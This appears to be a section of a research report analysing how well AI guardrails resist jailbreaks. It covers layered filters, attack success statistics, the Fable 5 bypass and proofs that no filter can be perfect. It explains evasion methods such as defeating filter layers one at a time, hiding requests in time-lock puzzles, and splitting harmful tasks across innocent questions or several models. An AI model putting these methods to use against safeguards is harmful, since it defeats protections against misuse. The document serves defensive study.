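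The success rates cannot be used to rank the twelve defences, because success was not defined the same way for all of them. For one defence it meant a harmful answer, for another an unwanted action by an agent, and for a third only a fixed phrase in the output. Nasr and colleagues also tested the defences one at a time. They write that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but give no separate figures for those combinations.

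Most of the filters were small language models, much weaker than the classifiers that now guard the leading commercial systems, so the results do not directly show that those classifiers fail. However, in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated technique, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that found universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, including one guarded by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

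### What a second layer adds

Engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. In general, the share that gets past both is

*m*₁ × *m*₂|₁,

where *m*₁ is the share the first filter misses and *m*₂|₁ is the share of *those* that the second also misses. If attacks that fool the first filter tend to be hard for the second too, *m*₂|₁ might be 40% instead of 5%. The pair then misses 2% of attacks, eight times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. If both filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing.

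Filters often have similar training data and underlying models, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. It was therefore useful that the two stages in the system built by Cunningham and colleagues made less similar mistakes than ordinary classifiers do. But even a low overlap, measured on a fixed set of attacks, does not guarantee much against an attacker who searches for inputs that get past both stages.

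An attacker may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time, in which case their difficulty adds up instead of multiplying. If a random change to an attack has a 5% chance of defeating each of two independent filters, defeating both with the same change takes 400 tries on average. An attacker who can defeat one filter, keep what worked and then turn to the other needs about 20 tries for each, or 40 in all.

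In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a layered system from open-weight models. The best standard attack succeeded on 0% of clearly harmful requests, and an attack designed for layers succeeded on 71%. The filters were small, but they were set to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which is far stricter than a commercial service could accept. McKenzie and colleagues still think layers are worthwhile, because even their best attack did worse than an ordinary jailbreak did on the same model without filters. They also recommend making all refusals look alike, so that an attacker cannot tell which layer stopped the request. In the example above, that would push the attacker back towards 400 tries.

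### A thousand tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try independently has a *p* = 0.1% chance of getting past the guardrail, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, in a thousand tries and about 95% in three thousand. To keep that chance to 1% over a thousand tries, the guardrail could fail only about once in 100,000 tries.

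Current models are some way from that. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. According to the formula, at least one of fifty attempts would succeed about 51% of the time against the first and 95% against the second.

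The formula probably overstates how often blind repetition succeeds. Single prompt injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At that rate, a hundred independent attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success, but the reported figure was 63.0%. Some targets are easy and others nearly impossible, so early attempts succeed on the easy ones and later attempts add little. Similarly, the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

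Attackers who learn from failure can do better than the formula predicts. When Nasr and colleagues used a language model to attack a defence called Data Sentinel, the model's first proposals all failed. Midway through training it found a few that partly worked, and quickly refined them into an attack that succeeded. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure raises the chance on the next try by 0.01 percentage points. The attacker then has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries, compared with about 10% without learning.

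Attackers can also do much worse, because failed attempts may give them away. Suppose each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. The chance that the attacker succeeds before he loses the account is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 0.1% and *d* = 1%, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding before he is banned, however patient he is. Without bans, he would eventually succeed. If he can open ten accounts, his chance rises to about 61%, even if he learns nothing from one account to the next. The value of a ban therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to get a new account.

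### The defenders' reply

Developers do not generally claim that they can stop every attacker forever. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any model. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks expensive and to find and fix the serious ones before criminals use them. On this view, safeguards should be judged by how much a determined expert has to spend to get past them, whether anyone notices and how long the method keeps working, rather than by whether the expert eventually succeeds.

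The evidence on how much effort attacks take is fairly good, at least for the best-defended subjects. It includes the fortyfold rise in expert time and the 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newest classifiers that produced no universal jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's July 2026 test, adds some detail on how much expertise helps attackers. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations that experts put together, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Neither approach found universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

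Expertise made weak guardrails much weaker but, in this test, did not break the strong ones. However, Timm and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks that adapt to the target's replies. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although UK AISI's experts had broken its cybersecurity safeguards in six hours that spring. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, which may explain some of the difference, but a fixed set of attacks is also likely to miss weaknesses that an adaptive expert would find.

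UK AISI spent months developing the automated attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the Institute's help. The Institute also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it expects that an ordinary user who set off so many warnings would probably lose their account. It therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since better classifiers that judge one exchange at a time may not be enough.

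This supports the defenders, but a test would be stronger evidence. UK AISI did not try the attack with bans in force, so nobody outside the companies knows how far it would have got. Both companies have since developed countermeasures against the method. Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers who can make fewer queries. The months of work the attack requires are probably a real obstacle for them, at least while the details remain unpublished.

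Fable 5 is an example of fast repair. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and on 12 June the US government responded to their report with export controls. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July.

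Fixing the flaw in less than three weeks was quick, but the model was unavailable for most of that time, and a company can't often take a model offline to repair it. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report, which is now a known attack. A new attacker can study the new classifier, just as the Amazon researchers studied the old one. Anthropic acknowledges that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than ordinary software flaws. Anthropic also had the advantage that the people who found this jailbreak reported it.

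According to Anthropic, the bypass exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, the jailbreak hardly changed the expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since drafted a scale for judging how much cybersecurity jailbreaks matter. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from zero to three: how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. Because the first score depends on what existing tools can do, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026 even if the guardrail hasn't improved.

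## Can any set of guardrails cover every possible input?

Anthropic calls full robustness "probably impossible", and several researchers have tried to prove that it is. They often start from the fact that a language model accepts any text. Someone who wants to break into a bank's computers can phrase the request as a question, a short story, a student's assignment or a poem, in any language, and can add any number of irrelevant sentences. The developer can write only a finite number of rules and collect a finite number of training examples.

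No developer can test more than a negligible share of possible prompts, even short ones. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adds that many prompts are ambiguous. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use might come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief.

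This argument proves little by itself, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many texts. For example, the rule "Block every prompt that contains the word *encryption*" covers even prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Amer and colleagues point out that a very simple program can enforce a family of such rules without error, in a single pass through the text. The rules can take some account of context, for instance by blocking a word unless a certain other word comes right after it.

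A trained classifier also classifies every prompt it can process, whether or not the prompt resembles its training examples. In that sense, guardrails already cover every input. The hard part is classifying inputs correctly, and how hard that is depends on what the developer wants to block. The rule about the word *encryption* is easy to enforce, but it blocks honest bankers and misses any thief who writes *cipher* instead.

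### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev's more ambitious proof, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Gödel had shown that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then it leaves some true statements unprovable. Chaitin found such statements by considering the lengths of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but printing a string of a million random digits usually takes a program about as long as the string itself.

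Vassilev argues that the set of prompts a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", which he calls Γ, is infinite. If Γ were finite, it would have a longest prompt, but an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of that prompt to make a longer one that also belongs to Γ.

He then chooses a number *n* and considers the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement must be true for infinitely many of its prompts.

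Suppose a checker program verifies proofs and never accepts a proof of something false. We write a search program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as it finds a valid proof that some *x* requires a program longer than *n* bits, it prints that *x* and stops.

The search program is short. Only the value of *n* changes in its text, and writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits. If it ever printed a prompt, a program of 10,020 bits would have printed something that provably requires a program of more than a million bits, which is a contradiction. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

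So far the argument works, at least for an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. But it does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past the guardrail. Every *x* in the proof comes from Γ, which by definition contains only prompts that the policy blocks.

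The problem is obvious with a guardrail that blocks everything. Γ then contains all prompts and every step of the proof holds, yet nothing evades the guardrail. The same is true of the rule against the word *encryption*. The checker cannot verify the program lengths of infinitely many prompts that contain the word, but the rule blocks them all because it doesn't depend on those lengths.

We might read Γ more charitably, as the set of prompts that the guardrail *should* block, whether or not it does. The proof still has no step from "we cannot prove how long a program *x* requires" to "*x* gets through". This reading also creates a new problem, because the search program, as Vassilev writes it, must tell which prompts belong to Γ, and a program that could do this for every prompt would already be a perfect guardrail.

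Vassilev offers a second version for real systems, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Γ is then finite, and programs of *n* bits or fewer may be able to print all of it. If they can, he says, the theorem holds because the checker cannot prove the statement. But the statement is then false, so the checker's failure to prove it is not a limitation.

If some prompt does require a longer program, the proof needs a search program shorter than *n*. But *n* cannot be much greater than the length of the longest prompt, because a program can print any prompt by containing it. At Vassilev's estimate of four characters per token, a million tokens come to about 32 million bits. The search program has to contain the checker, a word Vassilev also uses for the guardrails. A classifier with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits, about five hundred times too many. A small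 program for checking formal proofs would fit, but then the theorem would be about that program and not about the guardrail.

Vassilev's conclusion has nevertheless spread without much scrutiny. NIST announced it as proved, Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated it as an established result, and disesdi, who writes a newsletter on AI security, declared that "AI is unsecurable through guardrails". No one seems to have published a rebuttal of the proof, and Amer and colleagues, who work on the same question, do not cite it. Vassilev may well be right that attackers can evade every useful guardrail. But attackers' record of success, rather than his proof, supports both that claim and his practical advice to keep looking for weaknesses.

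### When a perfect guard exists

In a November 2026 preprint, Amer and colleagues rule out a guardrail that blocks everything by requiring it to pass permitted outputs as well as block forbidden ones. They define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that reads a prompt and the model's output and always returns a verdict of block or pass. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output the model can produce, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

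A policy is decidable if some program, given any text, always stops and correctly determines whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact guard exists for a model that can produce every finite text if and only if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate, since a program that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose that an exact guard exists, and take any text *w*. Go through all the prompts and all the random choices the model could make, until you find a prompt to which the model could reply with *w*. This search always ends, because the model can produce every text. Then give the guard that prompt together with *w*. Since the guard is exact, its verdict is correct. We can do this for any *w*, so we have a procedure that decides the policy. (It might take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability has nothing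 to do with speed.)

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, we could add a list of corrections and get an exact guard, which undecidability rules out. Fixing such a guard one failure at a time therefore never makes it perfect. A sound guard's mistakes are all permitted outputs that it blocks, and a permissive guard's are all forbidden outputs that it passes.

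Some policies that developers care about are undecidable, at least in their unrestricted form. Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a user's files. For any program *M*, we can write a new program that simulates *M* without touching any files, then deletes the user's files if *M* finishes. The new program violates the policy exactly when *M* finishes. A guard that enforced this policy without error could therefore determine, for every *M*, whether it finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that.

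Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this to nearly any policy that judges programs purely by what they do. Amer and colleagues prove similar results for policies against false statements of arithmetic and against messages that lead the recipient to do harm. The second result assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, so they stress that it is not a theorem about human persuasion.

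Restrictions can make a policy decidable again. For example, if we can calculate from a program's text how many steps it will take, a guard can run the program for that many steps and see what it does. For agents, a guard can also stop harmful actions as they occur instead of predicting them from the text.

Replacing the guard with better training does not avoid the limit. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model never writes a harmful program, there are also infinitely many harmless programs it cannot write, though these might be programs that nobody wants. Similarly, a commenter in the online discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* argues that, for software in general, a checker could confirm very strong security properties for almost every program people want to run and report that it cannot confirm them for the rest. This is consistent with Turing's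 result, although the commenter admits that building such a checker is extremely hard.

A guard that passed only confirmed programs would be sound, but Amer and colleagues warn that blocking the other outputs could itself reduce safety. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar approach that someone needs in order to recognise a vulnerability.

### Outputs of limited length

Every deployed model stops at some maximum length, so it has only finitely many possible outputs. The theorem does not apply here, because for a fixed policy a table could list the correct verdict for each output, and that table would be an exact guard. Nobody could build the table, which would need about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries for outputs of 1,000 tokens, but a much smaller exact guard might exist. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every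 length limit. They add that this does not rule out a guard for any particular limit, or even imply that it would need much computation.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, had already applied Rice's theorem to filters for outputs that describe programs. They recognised that limited length was a problem for this argument, and looked for a result that would hold even when length is limited. They reasoned that if a text is forbidden, so is an encrypted copy sent to someone who can decrypt it. They assumed that the model can carry out any reversible transformation the user describes, and that the filter does not know which ones the user can reverse.

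Suppose the filter permits a text *p* and forbids a text *q*. Some reversible code swaps the two and leaves every other text unchanged. When the filter receives *p*, it cannot distinguish the original *p* from an encrypted *q*, so the rule about encrypted copies requires it to forbid *p*. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so a filter that follows this rule must forbid everything or permit everything.

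As Amer and colleagues explain, this does not contradict the exact guard for limited outputs, because their policy is a fixed set of texts, whereas the policy here depends on what the recipient can decode. The argument's weak point is that a text counts as forbidden if it *might* be a disguise. To set up the code that swaps *p* and *q*, the user would already have to know *q*, so they would gain nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker needs a general method that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. Such methods exist, but they often produce scrambled text, which a filter can treat as suspicious.

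The assumption that models carry out every transformation correctly was also too strong for 2023 models, as Glukhov and colleagues say. Even Claude Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy on science questions under the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The strict version of the result covers only filters that check the output alone, so it does not apply to Anthropic's later exchange classifier, which also checks the request, or to its probe.

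### Filters that run faster than the model

A filter can also fail because it has too little computing time to determine what a prompt means. Developers want filters to use much less compute than the model, as Anthropic's newest ones do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can be reliable, if time-lock puzzles exist.

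A time-lock puzzle is an encrypted message that is quick to make but takes a set amount of time to open, even with many computers. In the best-known version, the solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *N*. Whoever made *N* by multiplying two prime numbers can take a shortcut. Suppose *N* is 77, or 7 × 11, and the starting number is 2. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Someone who knows the factors can calculate that the remainders repeat every 60 powers, because (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) is 60. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long, and cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can find a shortcut without the factors.

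In the theorem, an attacker locks a harmful request in such a puzzle and then disguises the puzzle as ordinary text. A language model normally chooses each token partly at random. The attacker generates a prompt the same way but replaces the random numbers with the encrypted message, which also looks random. The prompt therefore contains none of the scrambled text that might expose a simpler disguise. The target model recovers the message, spends the time needed to open the puzzle, and follows the hidden request. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

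Ball and colleagues also prove three related results that hold for much slower filters. These include any filter that is efficient in the usual sense, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

| What the filter cannot detect | Which filters fail | Cryptographic assumption | What the model does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Opens puzzles hidden in prompts |
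| Harmful prompts | All efficient ones | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Harmful prompts | All efficient ones | Public-key encryption exists | Decrypts messages that the attacker encrypts with its public key |
| Harmful outputs | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Hides puzzles in its answers |

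The result about outputs also requires an unusual kind of harm, one that depends on the solution to a puzzle that would take any efficient filter far too long to solve. Ball and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if a filter can easily recognise a harmful answer. A fifth theorem extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

All of these theorems have the form "there exists a model for which filtering fails". They refute the claim that every model has a reliable filter that uses little compute, but they do not show that any model now on sale lacks one. Ball and colleagues concede that the models they construct are contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses before. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed artificial until a thief used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good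 reason not to ignore such results, but the attack works only on a model that can recover and open these puzzles, and nothing in the proof suggests that ordinary training produces one.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters that have no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has that access, so the theorems do not apply to it, but only testing can show whether it works.

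### Worst-case and average error

These proofs concern the worst case. An exact guard must be right about every output the model could produce, however unlikely. A guard can fail this standard and still have a very low average error, which is the probability of a mistake on outputs drawn from a stated mix, such as a month of ordinary traffic.

Amer and colleagues prove that undecidability places no lower limit on a guard's average error. For any mix of outputs and any tolerance, say 0.1%, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 99.9% of the mix. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this collection and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, even an undecidable one. But building it requires someone to sort the collection correctly, and if the policy is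 undecidable, no single program can do that for every collection.

Another of their theorems shows that if the policy is undecidable and the guard makes random choices, there is always some output on which the guard is wrong at least half the time. The theorem guarantees only one such output, which may never come up, so it doesn't establish a high overall error rate.

Computer viruses provide a precedent. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. People still use antivirus software, which catches many viruses and misses others, and Cohen's theorem doesn't establish what share it catches. Glukhov and colleagues observe that detecting malware is also hard in practice, especially when its makers try to avoid detection.

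A developer can use a guard's average error on ordinary traffic to estimate how many honest users it will inconvenience, but can infer very little from it about how well the guard resists attackers, who look for the outputs on which it fails. The theorems don't help with that either, because they don't specify how long an attacker has to search. Vassilev says his proof doesn't give attackers a recipe.

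The proofs show that, for some policies, no guard on a model that can produce every text can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy forbids infinitely many outputs, no single program can examine the code of every guard on such a model and correctly determine whether it is sound. People can still prove that particular guards are sound. A regulator could therefore ask a developer for a proof about one system and one policy, but could not rely on an automatic procedure that works for all systems and policies.

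None of the theorems shows that the prevention gap grows with capability. The theorem about exact guards applies even to a program that types random letters, because such a program can produce every text. The other results depend more on what the model can do. A more capable model will probably be better at carrying out the disguises that Glukhov and colleagues describe. If it also takes more computing to run, it widens the difference in computing between the model and a filter of fixed size, which is the difference that matters in Ball and colleagues' result. But developers can give the filter more computing as their models grow.

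## Can a guardrail tell harm from the text of a request?

Amer and colleagues use "policy" to mean a rule that either always forbids a given text or always permits it. Many real policies can't take that form. A list of the security flaws in a hospital's software would help both the hospital's engineers and a criminal who wants to shut the hospital down. Even a guard that never misjudged a text couldn't tell from the list alone whether to allow it, because the harm depends on who receives it.

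In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, we cannot ask whether a model is safe until we specify where and how someone will use it. A model can't decide correctly whether to help if it lacks the facts that make the help harmful, and an attacker can leave those facts out of the request.

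Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An email tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks her to open an attachment. The text is like that of thousands of other emails, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation can work similarly. An attacker asks for accurate summaries of news stories and adds the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false ones did.

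Engineers in other fields already assess safety in context. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). Researchers working on the safety of the most advanced AI models more often consider questions that aren't tied to a particular use, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

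### A thousand identical requests

Suppose 1,000 people paste the same code into a chatbot and ask it, in identical words, to find the security flaws. Of these people, 990 own the code and 10 are intruders with a stolen copy. A guardrail that receives only the text has to apply the same rule to all 1,000 requests.

| Rule | Owners refused | Intruders helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everyone | 0 | 10 |
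| Refuse everyone | 990 | 0 |
| Refuse half, at random | 495 | 5 |

If the guardrail refuses a share *b* of the requests, it refuses on average 990*b* owners and helps 10(1 − *b*) intruders. A more intelligent guardrail cannot do better, because the text contains no information about who sent it. Its best estimate is that each request has a 1% chance of being malicious. Since that estimate is the same for all 1,000, no threshold can separate the owners from the intruders. Asking each user whether they own the code would not help, because all 1,000 would say yes.

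Intelligence can still help with choosing the rule. If an answer is worth *B* to an owner and does *H* of damage in an intruder's hands, answering everyone is better than refusing everyone when

990*B* > 10*H*,

or when *H* is less than 99 times *B*. For the code of a hobby website, a developer would probably answer. For the software that controls a power station, it might be better to refuse. Refusing at random gives a result somewhere between the two, so it never beats the better one.

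Real requests from attackers and honest users are rarely identical. Attackers often write differently, and a good classifier can learn the differences. The argument therefore matters most where the two groups' requests overlap, and attackers can increase the overlap by copying how honest people ask. They can't do this if almost no honest person would make the request. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

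Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but changed the essay after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject consented. Many developers still refuse to generate any nude images, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider that tradeoff worthwhile. A model cannot determine who owns the code either, but developers think honest users lose less when a model refuses to generate nude images than when it refuses to help with code.

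This also helps explain why classifiers have worked best on weapons. Few people have a good reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, and the possible damage is enormous, so a developer loses little by refusing everyone who asks. Narayanan and Kapoor write that to be *sure* a model could not help a bioterrorist, its developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. That is probably true, but a developer can withhold much of the most specific help and still answer most biologists. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of real traffic, though that figure doesn't measure how much a terrorist could learn from the answers the classifiers let through.

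*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which takes careful judgement. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse has some use but that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, such as in the scanners that check incoming email.

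Guardrails also refuse honest users for reasons other than missing context. *FORTRESS* (2025) pairs each of 500 expert-written prompts about weapons, political violence and crime with a harmless version. The text of the two versions differs, so a good enough model could in principle tell them apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low average risk score (14.09 out of 100) but refused the harmless versions more than any other model tested. Better models could reduce these errors, but not the ones in the example of the 1,000 requests.

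### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A user can also hide his purpose by asking several ordinary questions and combining the answers himself, without ever asking for the harmful thing. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works when a program asks the questions.

The researchers used a small language model as the attacker and a larger one as the target. A classifier checked every question and every answer. They chose multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that the classifier would block if someone asked them directly. The attacking model broke each one into innocent-looking questions, collected the target's replies and chose an answer. For comparison, the researchers also had the attacking model try a well-known automated jailbreak.

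To measure what the attacker learned, they compared the probability it gave to the correct answer before the attack, *p*₀, with the probability it gave afterwards, *p*₁. Their measure is

*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

The logarithm alone would score a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as one from 10% to 90%, although an attacker in the first case still knows almost nothing. Multiplying by *p*₁ makes the second rise count a hundred times as much. With natural logarithms, going from a blind guess among four options to 80% confidence would score about 0.93.

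| Attacking model | Method | Biology | Chemistry | Flags per attack (biology, chemistry) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | Innocent questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34, 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15, 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Innocent questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03, 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13, 0.58 |

In all four comparisons, the innocent questions yielded more than the jailbreak, though for Mistral on chemistry the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.317). The innocent questions also set off the classifier much less often. With Llama as the attacker, a typical attack of six exchanges on biology produced 0.03 warnings, so a provider that bans users after several warnings would rarely have noticed the attack.

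The study shows a problem with measuring safety by attack success rates. Most of these attacks failed by the usual definition, because the target never gave a forbidden answer. However, choosing the right option in a test is much easier than making a weapon, and the study used a small classifier that judged each exchange separately.

The result also limits Sharma and colleagues' argument for tolerating partial leaks, which depends on a novice being unlikely to get a good answer for every step. If a step has an innocent version, the model answers it as well as it can, so the attacker does not need luck. The argument still applies to steps that have no innocent version.

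Glukhov and colleagues also describe a guardrail that can guarantee a limit on what an attacker learns from a fixed number of questions. It sometimes returns nothing, more often when an answer could reveal more. They prove that such guarantees always reduce usefulness, since honest users want much of the same information.

The attacker can also divide the work between different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker open-weight model that mostly doesn't. The strong model did the difficult but harmless parts, and the weak model did the easy but harmful parts. The table shows how often this produced the harmful result, and how often each model did so alone using the better of two methods.

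| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code with a deliberate security flaw (Llama 2 70B, Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B, Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion 1.5, DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

Each model was tested alone in two ways, one of which had it do both parts of the job itself. The improvement therefore came from combining the models, not from dividing the task. The gain was not always large, since Mixtral wrote flawed code 25.3% of the time alone and 31.3% of the time with Claude 3 Opus.

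The tasks were artificial, and another language model, GPT-4, judged the code because security experts would have cost too much. Jones and colleagues also didn't try hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a jailbreak might have worked better on some tasks. They argue that the jump from 3% to 43% is too large for the judge's weaknesses to explain, which seems right.

Claude wrote sound code in the first experiment, and DALL-E drew clothed people. Neither did anything its developer would want to prevent. The developer also could not have found the harmful step in its records, because it happened in a different model, which the attacker could run on his own computer. Jones and colleagues conclude that testing one model at a time is not enough, and that a developer should repeat its assessment after release because any new model can create a dangerous combination.

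### What a longer record can show

If a guardrail can use the earlier conversation and the account's history as well as the text of a request, the 1,000 requests in the example are no longer identical.

Weak clues can quickly combine into strong evidence. If a request has a 1% chance of coming from an intruder, the odds are 1 to 99. A clue that is 1.5 times as common among intruders as among owners multiplies those odds by 1.5 and raises the chance to about 1.5%, which is too low to justify refusing anyone. But twenty such clues, if they are independent and all point the same way, multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and raise the chance to about 97%.

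Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point in a footnote. They consider reviewing an account far easier than judging requests one by one, because the reviewer may have hundreds of requests to go on and may also know that an attack has taken place, for instance when a disinformation campaign has used text from the model. Anderljung and Hazell, writing for GovAI, add that reviewing accounts can spare ordinary users, since the provider restricts only those who repeatedly produce forbidden content. But Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for outsiders to know how well such monitoring worked.

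Conversation history helps even against jailbreaks, because some spread the harmful request over several messages. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft described one in 2024 that begins with harmless questions and could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests can miss how models behave as a conversation develops.

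Attackers can use several accounts or providers so that no single record contains enough clues. The calculation above also assumed that attackers could not tell which clues the provider was looking for. A review that finds an intruder after twenty requests is usually too late to stop the first nineteen. Account history therefore weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against hosted systems as a whole, but it helps much less when a guardrail has to judge a new user's first request.

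### Giving less than a full answer

Besides answering in full or refusing, the guardrail could leave out the part of the answer that intruders want most. In the example, the model might list the flaws and suggest repairs but decline to write code that exploits them.

Suppose 990 owners and 10 intruders send the same request. A full answer is worth £10 to each owner and lets each intruder do £2,000 of damage. Answering everyone brings £9,900 in benefits and £20,000 in damage, so refusing is better. If an answer without exploit code is worth £8 to each owner and lets each intruder do only £300 of damage, the benefits are £7,920 and the damage is £3,000. The guardrail still cannot distinguish the two groups, but the owners get most of what they need.

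Withholding part of an answer works only if owners and intruders want different parts of it, which is partly true in computer security. Anthropic wants its model Claude Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, because defenders need to repair them, but it blocks the model from writing exploits automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the repair itself. A skilled intruder would therefore lose less than a novice from an answer without the exploit, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that a second model could sometimes supply the missing part.

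A provider can also pass the request to a weaker model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic notifies the user and has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead.

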